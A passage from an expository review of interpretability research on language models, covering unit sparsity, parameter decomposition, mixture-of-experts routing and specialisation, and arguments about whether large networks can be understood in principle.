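The older claim that most units are a jumble therefore no longer looks right, at least for the modern models researchers have examined. Superposition may still occur, and whole units may not be the right parts for every purpose. For example, the tanh networks studied by Saha and colleagues had separable computations that nobody could find by sorting units.

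### How many units work at once

Readable units would help most if only a few were important at a time. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its experts. For each token, they switched off the 92.2% of units with the weakest activations in the chosen experts. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

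inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asked what happens as models grow. The study covered 23 open models and allowed each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. All four families of ordinary (non-expert) models showed the same pattern, although the rise was only 1.4-fold in one of them.

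With 286,000 units, about 41 billion pairs might interact. Many of those units may make tiny contributions that researchers could safely summarise, and a particular behaviour may depend on far fewer units, as verb agreement did. But researchers who had labelled every unit would still have to work out how hundreds of thousands of them combine.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for parts in the weights themselves. A small example shows the idea. Suppose that a layer has two inputs and two outputs:

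- output 1 = 3x1 + x2
- output 2 = x1 + 3x2

The same calculation can be split into two pieces, although all four weights seem to matter all the time. Piece P computes x1 + x2 and adds twice that sum to both outputs. Piece Q computes x1 − x2, adds it to output 1 and subtracts it from output 2. Q can be removed when the inputs are equal, because it computes zero, and P can be removed for the same reason when they are opposite, such as 1 and −1. A layer that only ever receives equal or opposite inputs therefore needs just one piece at a time.

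Each of these pieces reads one direction and writes one direction, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues split each table of weights in a language model into many such pieces. They train the pieces to meet four requirements:

- Together with a small remainder, the pieces add up to the original weights.
- As few pieces as possible are necessary for any one token.
- The model still works if someone removes the unnecessary pieces in any combination, wholly or partly.
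- Each piece is as simple as possible.

The third requirement guards against pieces that cancel each other out, as the two connections did in the Space Invaders network. If one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, both might seem unnecessary until someone removes only one. Nobody can test every combination, so Bushnaq and colleagues try random ones and use an optimiser to search for the most damaging ones.

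They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the tables that convert tokens to and from numbers. The method used about 10,000 pieces, of which 205 were necessary for an average token. Pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, so the heads engineers had built into the model weren't its natural parts. They also edited some pieces by hand, which had a predictable effect on how the model predicts emotions.

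Of these methods, parameter decomposition comes closest to looking for modules directly. It doesn't need a list of functions in advance, whereas Saha and colleagues had to specify two. It searches for parts that can be removed when the network isn't using them. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this assumes the network is modular, since a network that used everything on every input would have no such parts.

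How closely the decomposed model matches the original depends on which pieces are removed. With all the pieces switched on, its loss is 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the necessary pieces, the loss rises to about 2.94, which the original had reached after 12% of its training. Partly removing unnecessary pieces at random gives 2.84, which the original had reached after 27%. The worst combinations do far more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the predictions moved from the original's on a scale where 0 means no difference. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the score was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. This means that some supposedly unnecessary pieces still matter in combination, though Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition has to survive every possible attack.

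The pieces are also very small. Each belongs to a single table of weights, while a module for a whole task would probably involve many tables. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping pieces into larger components, but they rarely used it because the pieces were usually easy to interpret alone. Nobody has yet used parameter decomposition to list a language model's larger modules.

### Reaching larger models

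Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, point out that a table of weights can be split in many ways. The two-input layer, for example, could be split into one piece for everything that depends on x1 and another for everything that depends on x2, instead of P and Q. With equal or opposite inputs, both pieces would always be necessary, but if the layer only ever received one input at a time, this would be the better split. The weights alone can't determine which split is right, because that depends on the activity the network produces.

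Cao and colleagues therefore learn the pieces and a set of features together, so that each piece reads or writes one feature. They train the pieces to reproduce the output of the table they come from, rather than relying on the model's final answer many layers later. This let them work with models of up to 8 billion parameters, but in the main comparison they split only one table per model.

To test whether the pieces made sense, they gave a language model four texts that activated one piece and a fifth that belonged to another, and asked it to find the odd one out. The language model was right 62% of the time for their pieces of Gemma 2 2B, and 20% of the time, no better than guessing, for pieces from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. They also recovered much of a well-known circuit that identifies who receives something in a sentence, including pieces that detect a repeated name.

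Cao and colleagues left out the requirement that the model keep working when any combination of unnecessary pieces is removed, because it had mixed or harmful effects in their experiments. Yet that requirement is what makes the pieces in the smaller study resemble modules. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) splits the weight tables of a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, into units with few connections, mainly to find compact circuits for particular behaviours. So far, only a very small model has passed the strictest test of separability, and only in part.

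### Features that are curves

Autoencoders and decompositions into rank-one pieces both rely on the assumption that the important parts of a network are directions, but some of what networks represent doesn't fit on a line. For example, the small networks that learned clock arithmetic arranged numbers in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

An autoencoder can only approximate a circle with a set of separate directions. Suppose it has n of them, evenly spaced, and uses the nearest one for each point. On a circle of radius 1, the worst point lies halfway between two directions, and the error there is

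sin(180° / n)

With 12 features the worst error is 0.26, and getting it below 0.05 takes 63 features. Larger dictionaries would therefore contain narrower and narrower features for the same circle, which is another way features can split.

The loss matters most for interactions. Adding three hours on a clock is a single operation, a quarter turn of the circle. A graph of 63 features would show it as 63 separate connections, and someone would have to notice that they all do the same thing.

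According to a 2024 note on Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work, most methods would need little change to handle features with several dimensions, as long as features still combine by addition. If they don't, researchers would have to start again. Tigges and colleagues considered whether the meaningful parts of a network are curved surfaces rather than units, and concluded that units work well. Both could be true, since each unit might cover one stretch of a curve. In the clock networks, the disc became visible only when researchers analysed related units together.

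### Descriptions in words

Some researchers ask a language model to describe a network's activity in words instead of listing its features. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) lists 1.3 million explanations contributed by its users, alongside data on 8.6 million units from nine models. With so many descriptions, it is also important to check them.

Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions of units by giving them to a language model. From a description alone, the model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate a unit strongly or was random text. Random text is an easy comparison, so the team also ran a harder test. They switched a unit off and replaced its strong activations with values that a language model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Research agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated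 units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

A natural language autoencoder describes the activity of a whole layer in ordinary text, and another network has to rebuild the activity from that text. A sparse autoencoder works similarly but uses a list of features instead of text. In a comment on Anthropic's workspace study, Viswanath describes using a natural language autoencoder on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. He inserted the part of a concept that lies outside the workspace and asked the model what it noticed. The model never named the concept, but the autoencoder named it almost every time. This is only a forum comment, but it suggests that such descriptions can capture some of the activity that a model can't report.

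A description of this kind shows what is present but not which parts produced it or how the model will use it. The network that writes the description is also a language model, so researchers have to judge that network by its results.

The methods complement one another to some extent, because each has a different part and a different test:

| Method | Part it finds | How researchers check it | What it leaves out |
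|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Directions in one layer's activity | Rebuild the activity and see how well the model still predicts text | How features interact, and any activity it can't rebuild |
| Circuit tracing | Features and their links on one prompt | Change features in the original model | Most inactive features, and how the links change across prompts |
| Single units | Units, or their positive and negative poles | Remove or strengthen units | How the many active units combine |
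| Parameter decomposition | Small pieces of the weights | Remove unnecessary pieces, ideally in many combinations | How pieces form larger modules |
| Curved features | Shapes that span several directions | Analyse related units together | Which later parts use the shape, and how |
| Verbal descriptions | A text about a unit or a layer's activity | Use the text to predict or rebuild the activity | The steps that produced the activity |

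## Language models built from separate experts

Engineers divide a mixture-of-experts language model into modules before training starts, whereas researchers have to search for the modules in an ordinary language model. Each layer has many separate blocks of units, called experts, instead of one large block, and a small component called a router sends each token to a few of them. Experts in the same layer are modules in the sense that they have no connections to one another. If people can understand any large network one module at a time, it should be this kind.

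Modules that are wired separately don't necessarily have separate functions, as Béna and Goodman found with their two groups of units. Experts are also less isolated than they look, because experts in different layers read from and add to the same running sum.

### How a router chooses

At every layer, the model does the following for each token:

1. The router multiplies the running sum by a table of weights, which gives one score per expert.
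2. It keeps the few experts with the highest scores. The others do nothing for this token.
3. It turns the scores into positive weights, with larger weights for higher scores.
4. The chosen experts process the running sum. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds the results to the running sum.

Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the router keeps the top two. The layer usually gets their weights by taking the exponentials of their scores, 7.39 and 2.72, and scaling them to add up to 1. It then adds 0.73 times the first expert's output to 0.27 times the second's. (Some models calculate weights across all the experts before choosing, so the chosen experts' weights add up to less than 1.) Whether an expert runs depends on the other experts' scores as well as its own. If a different word earlier in the text raised the third expert's score from 0 to 1.1, the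 third expert would replace the second, even though the second's score hadn't changed.

Without some correction, training tends to favour a few experts and leave the rest nearly unused. Developers often prevent this by adding a load-balancing penalty to the training objective:

α × N × sum over experts of (share of tokens sent to the expert × average probability the router gives it)

N is the number of experts, and α is a small constant such as 0.01. With four experts and one expert per token, a perfectly even split makes the part after α equal to 4 × 4 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 1. Sending every token to the same expert with complete confidence makes it 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. The penalty doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it can push a router to send legal text to an expert that mostly handles recipes because that expert is underused.

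OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers, each of which picks 4 of 32 experts. The number of possible combinations in one layer is

(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 35,960

Each layer selects its experts separately, so 24 layers allow 35,960²⁴ combinations, or about 10^109. Most of these will never occur, but very many do. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) counted the paths that tokens took through a small model with 24 layers of 16 experts. They recorded only the top-scoring expert in each layer, which leaves about 10^29 possible paths. Over 7.18 million tokens, they found 6.26 million different paths. The tokens did cluster into a small fraction of the possible paths, as they say, but there were almost as many paths as tokens. Nobody could explain such a model by listing its paths and saying what each one does.

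### Less crowding inside each expert

Experts may still be easier to understand than ordinary blocks, because features in superposition interfere with one another, and features that go to different experts can't interfere in that layer.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this idea on toy networks that compressed 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them. One network had a single block with all 20 dimensions, and the others divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The single block relied most on superposition, and the other networks relied on it less the more experts they had. The single block also reconstructed the features more accurately, though its advantage shrank as the number of experts rose.

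This is encouraging, but an expert with less superposition can still store unrelated features. It could store one for bruises and another for diodes without any interference between them. The artificial features were also independent, so the experiment can't show whether related features end up in the same expert. Even in this simple setting, many experts stored no feature free of superposition. In a larger set of toy networks with ordinary random starting values, this was true of 461 of 1,000 experts.

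### Experts with narrow jobs

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts in real mixture-of-experts language models can be understood as wholes. They first compared the units inside experts with those in ordinary models, using 12 models and 58 concepts. The concepts came from parts of speech, computer code, ordinary text and LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics.

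For each concept, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect it from between 1 and 64 units. If one unit is enough, the concept probably has a unit largely to itself. They graded the probes with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A perfect probe scores 1. In the mixture-of-experts models, one unit was often nearly as good as 64, while single units in ordinary models did much worse. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, beat an ordinary model from the same family that uses seven times as many. Models that used a smaller share of their experts for each token also tended to score higher.

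Herbst and colleagues then labelled hundreds of whole experts in three models. For each expert, they found the 20 passages in which it made its largest single contribution to the running sum, measured as the size of its output multiplied by its router weight. They gave a language model these passages, along with the words the expert was promoting at those moments, and asked for a one-sentence description. A second language model used the description to tell passages where the expert was active from passages where it wasn't. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8.

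Many experts have narrow tasks. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX, and another completes chemical names. An expert in the model Qwen3 specialises in the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts generally carry out particular tasks rather than cover broad subjects such as biology.

To check that the labels matched what the experts do, the researchers wrote 20 new test sentences for each of 30 experts in OLMoE. Each sentence had a word that should activate the expert and a later word that the expert should promote. In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the expected word. When the sentence was written for a different expert, the router did not select the expert in 80% of cases.

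These results are weaker than they sound. OLMoE uses only 8 of the 64 experts in a layer for each token, so being in the top eight means little more than being selected. If experts were selected at random, each would be absent for 87.5% of tokens on average, so an absence rate of 80% isn't evidence of specialisation. The useful finding is that the labels predicted selection on the matching sentences most of the time, compared with one time in eight by chance. But this only tests whether an expert does the job on its label, not whether it also does other jobs.

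### Experts with many unrelated jobs

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) started from the router instead, asking whether the kinds of content each expert handles are related, such as anatomy and diseases, or unrelated. Each expert has to handle several kinds because text contains far more of them than a layer has experts.

They used sparse autoencoders to list the features present at each token in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. For each expert, they estimated how much each feature contributed to the router selecting that expert, and kept the 20 features that best distinguished the tokens it received. They described these features in words and grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

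If an expert had a single subject, all 20 of its features should fall into one cluster. If the features were random, any given cluster would miss all 20 with probability (49/50)²⁰ = 0.668, so the expected number of occupied clusters would be

50 × (1 − 0.668) = 16.6

In the deepest layer tested in each model, the actual averages were 11.3 clusters for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE. One expert handled instructions in C code as well as herbs and spices. Another responded to words for bruises, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

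Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why one expert may handle a mixture of unrelated subjects. Such subjects rarely occur together, so they can share an expert with little interference, much as rare features can share units. Load balancing may also contribute, because its penalty encourages the model to spread each training batch's tokens over all the experts. When a batch contains only a few subjects, this splits each subject among several experts.

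The averages are about a third of the way from chance to a single cluster, so experts have some coherence. One cluster out of 50 is also a strict standard, because a medical expert could easily have features in separate clusters for anatomy, drugs and hospitals. An expert that closed every kind of bracket might look scattered too, if its features came from mathematics, programming and legal citations. But it's hard to think of a single task that would involve both C code and herbs.

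The team also wrote descriptions that list an expert's jobs, based on its 45 most useful features. A language model then used each description to predict whether the expert was active in new passages. These descriptions had an average F1 score of 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 for a method that looks up which tokens usually go to the expert. On OLMoE the scores were 0.60 and 0.34. The descriptions are clearly better than the lookup method but far from a full explanation. On gpt-oss-20b, fewer than half of the passages that the language model matched to an expert activated it.

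### Why the two studies disagree

When Lasy and colleagues tested the labelling method from *The Expert Strikes Back*, it scored only 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. Herbst and colleagues had reported scores mostly above 0.8, including on OLMoE. Part of the gap comes from the mix of passages. Suppose that a label correctly matches 80% of the passages where an expert is active and wrongly matches 20% of the others:

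| | Test used by Herbst and colleagues | Test used by Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Passages with the expert active | 10 | 15 |
| Passages without | 10 | 85 |
| Hits | 8 | 12 |
| Misses | 2 | 3 |
| False alarms | 2 | 17 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The same label scores far lower in the second test because there are more chances for false alarms. Someone who always answered "active" would score 0.67 in the first test and 0.26 in the second. The mix of passages doesn't fully explain the lower score, though, since 0.31 is well below 0.55. Lasy and colleagues also told their language model to reject loose matches, and they didn't restrict the test to passages where the expert was especially active.

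That last difference matters because the LaTeX expert could contribute most when it closes a LaTeX bracket even if the router usually selects it for other tokens. OLMoE's router sends each expert in a layer an average of one token in eight. Closing brackets in LaTeX are much rarer than that in ordinary text, so most of the tokens the expert receives must be something else, unless it receives far fewer than average. The 20 passages with its largest contributions could still all involve brackets.

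Herbst and colleagues describe an expert's strongest outputs, while Lasy and colleagues describe what leads the router to select that expert. Neither study gives a complete account of an expert. Its many weaker outputs may matter when added together, and knowing why the router sends a token to an expert doesn't explain what the expert does with it.

Choosing the best expert for each concept also makes the probing results look cleaner than they would for a typical expert. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, which gives 1,024 candidates for each concept. With that many candidates, some can score well by chance, just as about 11 of 1,024 people tossing a fair coin ten times will get at least nine heads. The probes did better than coin tosses, and the ordinary models were also scored on their best layer, but an ordinary model has only one block per layer. The larger number of candidates could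 explain some of the advantage of models that use a smaller share of their experts, because these models tend to have more experts. Mixtral, which scored lower, has 8 per layer, and Qwen3 has 128.

The probes also received only the tokens the router had sent to the expert, so the router may already have done much of the sorting. If 90% of the tokens reaching an expert contained the concept, a probe that always output "yes" would score 0.95.

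Having more experts could make each one's job narrower, but the evidence is mixed. Herbst and colleagues got their best labels on Qwen3, which had the most experts of the three models they labelled. But Lasy and colleagues found almost as many clusters per expert in OLMoE, with 64 experts per layer, as in gpt-oss-20b, with 32. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a model with 1,024 experts per layer, in which 86% of the experts used for the word "bank" changed between a river and a financial context. This shows that the routing is sensitive to context, but an expert used for river banks could also have other jobs.

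Some of the findings are compatible, since units inside an expert can have less mixed functions than units in an ordinary model even if the expert as a whole has a mixture of functions. Both teams also reject the popular idea that one expert handles biology and another handles law. They disagree about whether an expert is a good unit of explanation. Herbst and colleagues propose treating each expert as a module that one sentence can describe, whereas Lasy and colleagues find that most experts need a list of functions. The evidence favours the list for the full range of tokens an expert handles, because the one-sentence labels did poorly in the broader test on a model for which they had originally done well.

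Dividing a language model into useful parts may require splitting individual experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched six models for the units that contribute most to different kinds of text, such as mathematics, medicine and code. They kept the top 6.25% of units in each layer. The selected units overlapped by 58 to 74% between two samples of the same kind of text, and by 15 to 24% between different kinds. Units for the same subject tended to gather in certain experts, but those experts also contained units for other subjects. This would explain why researchers can find experts that are more active on medical text but not an expert that is only for medicine.

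### An experiment that could decide

To test fairly whether experts are functional modules, researchers would choose experts at random and write a one-sentence label for each. They would then remove each expert and measure the damage on every token that the router normally sends to it. If nearly all the damage fell on tokens that fit the label, the expert would be a functional module. If much of it fell on other tokens, the label would describe only the most visible of the expert's several jobs. Researchers would also need to remove experts in combination, because the remaining experts may compensate when only one is removed.

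In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed seven of the eight active experts for a token at several early and middle layers of OLMoE. This lowered the probability of the correct next token by less than 8% on average (geometric mean). Doing the same in the last layer lowered it by about 35%. Removing a single expert from an early layer might therefore reveal little about what that expert does. In three models, they also tested four common statistics, including how often the router selects an expert. None reliably predicted which active experts were the ones whose removal would do more damage.

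In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) report the closest existing experiment, which tested groups of experts in Command A+, an open model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. They picked 16 experts for each of six areas: Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general knowledge. Before removing any, they set two conditions for calling a group a module. Removing the group had to damage its own area more than removing 16 random experts would, and it could damage any other area at most a third as much as its own.

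Only the Arabic group was clearly separate. Without it, the model became about as uncertain about the next Arabic token as if it were choosing among 49 equally likely options, up from about 8. English was the next most affected, but the damage was less than a quarter as large on the scale the team used. For other groups, the result depended on the measurement. Removing the mathematics group lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics questions and 11 on general questions, so it failed the accuracy test, but it looked separate when the team measured how likely the model was to produce the correct answers. The accuracy tests were small, with only 25 mathematics questions.

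The method may also have made the model look less modular than it is. Salomone and colleagues defined each group as a list of 16 expert numbers and switched off the experts with those numbers in every layer. Gu and colleagues point out that expert 30 in one layer has no special relationship to expert 30 in the next. Choosing the experts for each area separately in each layer might have produced cleaner groups.

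### How experts work together across layers

Even a perfect description of every expert would leave out how experts in successive layers work together. Neither Herbst and colleagues nor Lasy and colleagues explain this, although both suggest studying sequences of experts.

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) made the main attempt to understand these models in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*. They followed about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish through nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, recording each token's path as the top-scoring expert in each layer. Tokens that took exactly the same path usually had related meanings, even in different languages. One path included "cholesterol", "sugar" and "grasa", the Spanish word for fat. In Qwen3, a colon tended to take different paths depending on whether it introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or appeared in computer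 code.

Paths like these seem more coherent than single experts, but cooperation between the experts may not be the reason. Nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths, so two tokens that share one must have similar activity throughout. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, show that similar activity leads to similar routing simply because a router multiplies the activity by a table of weights. The paths may therefore mostly reflect organisation already present in the running sum. If so, as Wang and colleagues argue, explaining what experts specialise in is at least as hard as explaining that activity.

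Ye and colleagues also conclude that experts influence the next layer's router by transforming the part of the running sum that their own router can't read. A router with 32 experts can read at most 32 directions in the running sum, so they split the sum into a readable part and an unreadable part. The readable part predicted the current layer's top expert almost perfectly but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. The unreadable part predicted the next layer's top expert 65 to 75% of the time. But most of the running sum carries over from one layer to the next, so the unreadable part might predict that expert well even if the current layer's experts changed nothing relevant. A better test would be to remove an expert's output and see whether the next router chooses differently.

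A path also follows only one token. If a mixture-of-experts model answered the earlier question about Dallas, one expert might add "Texas" to the running sum at "Dallas", attention might carry it forward, and a different expert might use it several words later to produce "Austin". Each token's path would show which experts ran there, but not that the second expert had used the first one's output.

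## Is the difficulty one of principle?

Researchers can explain only part of what a large language model does, even when engineers have built it from separate experts. Better methods might change that, or large networks might be impossible to understand in principle. The argument that they are impossible to understand goes like this:

1. To understand a network, a person needs a description of it that is far shorter than the network itself.
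2. Such a description exists only if the network has nearly independent parts or other strong regularities.
3. Large trained networks have too little of either.
4. So nobody can understand them in this sense.

The argument is about explaining how a whole network works, not just simulating it or predicting one of its answers. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes a similar view that researchers often meet, that accurate explanations of a system become more complex as the system does, until they are useless to people. Potts replies that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and can inspect them completely, and that biologists haven't given up. That is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show which step of the argument is wrong.

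### Go, balloons and evolved systems

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, make the strongest case that some skills have no short description. Their first example is noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), which has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three simple rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. If a game of Go has 800 moves and each offers 100 reasonable options, there are 100^800, or 10^1,600, possible games. A rule that eliminated half of them would still leave 5 × 10^1,599. Lillicrap and Kording think that good play depends on so many rules that, however many a person could learn, the rest would still improve play a great deal.

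A network that deals with the everyday world should be even harder to summarise. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, often belong to children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. Nobody could work out these facts from a general principle. People know about roughly 30,000 categories of objects, and anything that performs as well as a person has to store similar knowledge. When they were writing, researchers could not easily shrink networks that recognise objects in photographs below about 100,000 parameters, and people couldn't understand even the shrunken networks.

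Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking every atom. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a similar summary exists for a brain, because the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, reaches a similar conclusion by examining how scientists reverse engineer a system. They take it apart, find out what each part does, and put the results back together. This works only if the parts do much the same thing alone as they do together, which is roughly what Simon meant by near-decomposable. Schierwagen argues that neuroscientists assume this about the brain without good evidence. The biologist Richard Levins had pointed out that the parts of an evolved system develop together,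 so it may not be clear what the parts are. The same worry applies to artificial networks, because training changes all their parts together.

Some scientists reply that such systems only look impossible to take apart because the mathematics isn't good enough yet. Schierwagen answers with the work of Robert Rosen, a theoretical biologist who defined a complex system as one that has models no computer can run. On this view, taking a complex system apart destroys what made it complex. But a language model is itself a computer program, so Rosen's definition would make it a simple system, however strongly its parts interact. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment whether a language model can be taken apart.

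### Who has to hold the explanation?

The argument assumes that a person must be able to hold the whole explanation in mind, but an AI system can hold a much longer one and answer questions about it. Researchers have begun to automate writing such explanations. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines whether each weight in a language model could have its own description. A program sets one weight to zero and finds the places in a text where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes possible rules for when the weight matters, for example that it matters near words like "called" and "shouted".

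To test a rule, the program removes the weight everywhere, then restores it only where the rule applies. Suppose that removing the weight increases the model's loss by 10 units, and restoring it where the rule applies cuts that increase to 2. The rule then accounts for 80% of the effect. The program also tries restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't apply, which should make little difference. If this cuts the increase from 10 to 9, it accounts for 10% of the effect. The rule's score is the lower of 80% and 100% − 10% = 90%, so it scores 80% and passes the team's threshold of 75%. A rule that applies to more than half the text doesn't count, because it is too vague.

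The team repeated the test on ten samples of new text and counted only weights whose rules reliably passed:

| Model | Share of nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on Python code | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 10% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model trained on general text | 0.4% |

Training had forced about 98 or 99% of the weights in the sparse models to zero. Most of the remaining weights still had no reliable rule for when they matter, and such a rule doesn't describe what a weight contributes. However, a complete set of these rules would have tens of thousands of entries, too many for a person to remember but easy for an AI system to search.

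Would someone who could consult such a system understand the network? They could get correct answers to particular questions, but they would have to trust the AI system to have checked the rest of the network. A reader commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Leo Gao of OpenAI, points out that a perfect answer to even a specific question requires showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network invalidates it.

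People already share explanations that are too long for one person. No single engineer knows every part of an airliner, but the engineers understand it together because its parts interact in limited ways, so each team can rely on short summaries of what the other teams' parts do. A person with an AI assistant could understand a network in the same way if each question depended on only a small part of the explanation. The person wouldn't need a short description of the whole network, but would probably need one of whatever they were asking about.

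### Explaining the training instead

Networks with nearly independent parts can have short descriptions, but so can other networks. Suppose a network multiplies together 1,000 numbers, each of them +1 or −1. As in the a × b example, the output depends on all the inputs together, but one sentence describes the network completely: the output is −1 when an odd number of the inputs are −1, and +1 otherwise. So Schierwagen is wrong if he means that near-decomposability is necessary for any kind of understanding.

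The second premise allows for this by including "other strong regularities". But that makes the premise almost true by definition, since anything that makes a much shorter description possible could count as a regularity.

Lillicrap and Kording instead propose looking for the short description in the code used to build and train a network. A few pages of code can specify the network's architecture, its objective and the rule that adjusts its weights. People understand this code well enough to teach it, and to change it when they want a different network. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that neuroscientists likewise study how brains develop and learn, because the rules for development and learning are probably much simpler than the connections that result.

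Knowing how a network was trained can help explain its mechanism. For example, the type of attention in a small transformer helped determine whether it learned the clock or the pizza method of addition. But the same training can often produce more than one mechanism. Knowing how Lappalainen and colleagues trained their 50 fly vision models is not enough to determine which mechanism a particular model has.

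The code is also only a small part of what determines a language model. The rest is trillions of words of training text, which nobody can summarise without losing most of the detail. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge the same problem with the photographs used to train image networks. Understanding the training can explain why a model tends to predict text well, but not why it refused one request and accepted another, or whether it got an answer by reasoning or by a shortcut.

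### Missing structure or hidden structure

The claim that large networks have too little structure is the hardest to assess, because they may have structure that researchers haven't found. Saha and colleagues found separate computations in their tanh networks only by looking beyond whole units. Arora and colleagues found compact circuits made of ordinary units after many researchers had stopped looking for such circuits.

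A network can hold a lot of knowledge and still use a simple mechanism. Nobody can shorten a phone book much without losing numbers, but anyone can explain how to look up a number. A language model might similarly use one mechanism to recall thousands of capital cities, and a person could then understand the mechanism without learning all the capitals. Lillicrap and Kording are probably right that a description without those facts couldn't do the model's job, but an explanation doesn't have to. Go is a better example for them, because a strong player's judgement of a position may not divide neatly into facts and a method for using them.

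Even if a simple circuit exists, finding it can take an enormous amount of computation. Suppose a researcher wants the smallest set of units that still gives the right answer with all the others switched off. Testing one set is easy, but even 100 units form about 10^30 possible sets. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many searches of this kind are NP-hard or worse. A fast method that solved an NP-hard problem in every case could also be used to quickly solve a huge range of other problems for which computer scientists have sought fast methods for decades without success. Most experts think no such method exists.

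Limiting the number of layers doesn't remove the difficulty, and Adolfi and colleagues also showed that accepting an approximate answer doesn't help in general. Adolfi and van Rooij had already argued in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (2023) that the task would stay hard even if researchers could remove every practical obstacle to studying a circuit.

Less ambitious searches are much easier. Adolfi and colleagues showed how to quickly find a quasi-minimal circuit, a working circuit with at least one unit it can't do without. If a researcher switches off a network's units one by one until none are left, the network works at the start and fails at the end, so at some point switching off a single unit must break it. The units that were on just before that point form a quasi-minimal circuit. The researcher can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range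 where it could be, which takes about 20 tests for a million units. However, the circuit may still contain many units that do nothing useful.

The hardness proofs rule out a fast method that works for every possible network, including networks designed to encode difficult puzzles. Typical trained networks may be easier. Deciding whether a logical formula can be true is also NP-hard, but engineers routinely do this for very large formulas with programs called SAT solvers, which exploit structure in the formulas that come up in practice. Adolfi and colleagues consider whether trained networks might have similarly helpful structure, and think the evidence so far suggests they don't.

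These results concern how long it takes to find a circuit, so they don't support the premise that large networks lack structure. A circuit can be small and simple even if finding it would take longer than anyone can wait. People can also understand a network without finding its smallest circuit, as long as the one they find is small enough to follow and the network uses it.

### Training networks to be understandable

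Researchers can train networks to have structure instead of searching for it. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example, a controller that kept a car in its lane using 19 control neurons. It followed attempts to reuse the circuit that makes a worm back away from a tap. In *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018), that circuit balanced a pendulum. The neurons that kept the pendulum from falling to the left included AVA, which makes a worm crawl backwards, and those that kept it from falling to the right included AVB, which makes a worm crawl forwards.

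*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) similarly explains one neuron in a lane-following controller as providing finer control when the car was to the right of the lane's centre. But the 19 neurons relied on an ordinary image network to turn the camera's pictures into a short list of features, and explaining the neurons doesn't explain how that network recognises a road. Lane keeping is also a much narrower task than what a language model does.

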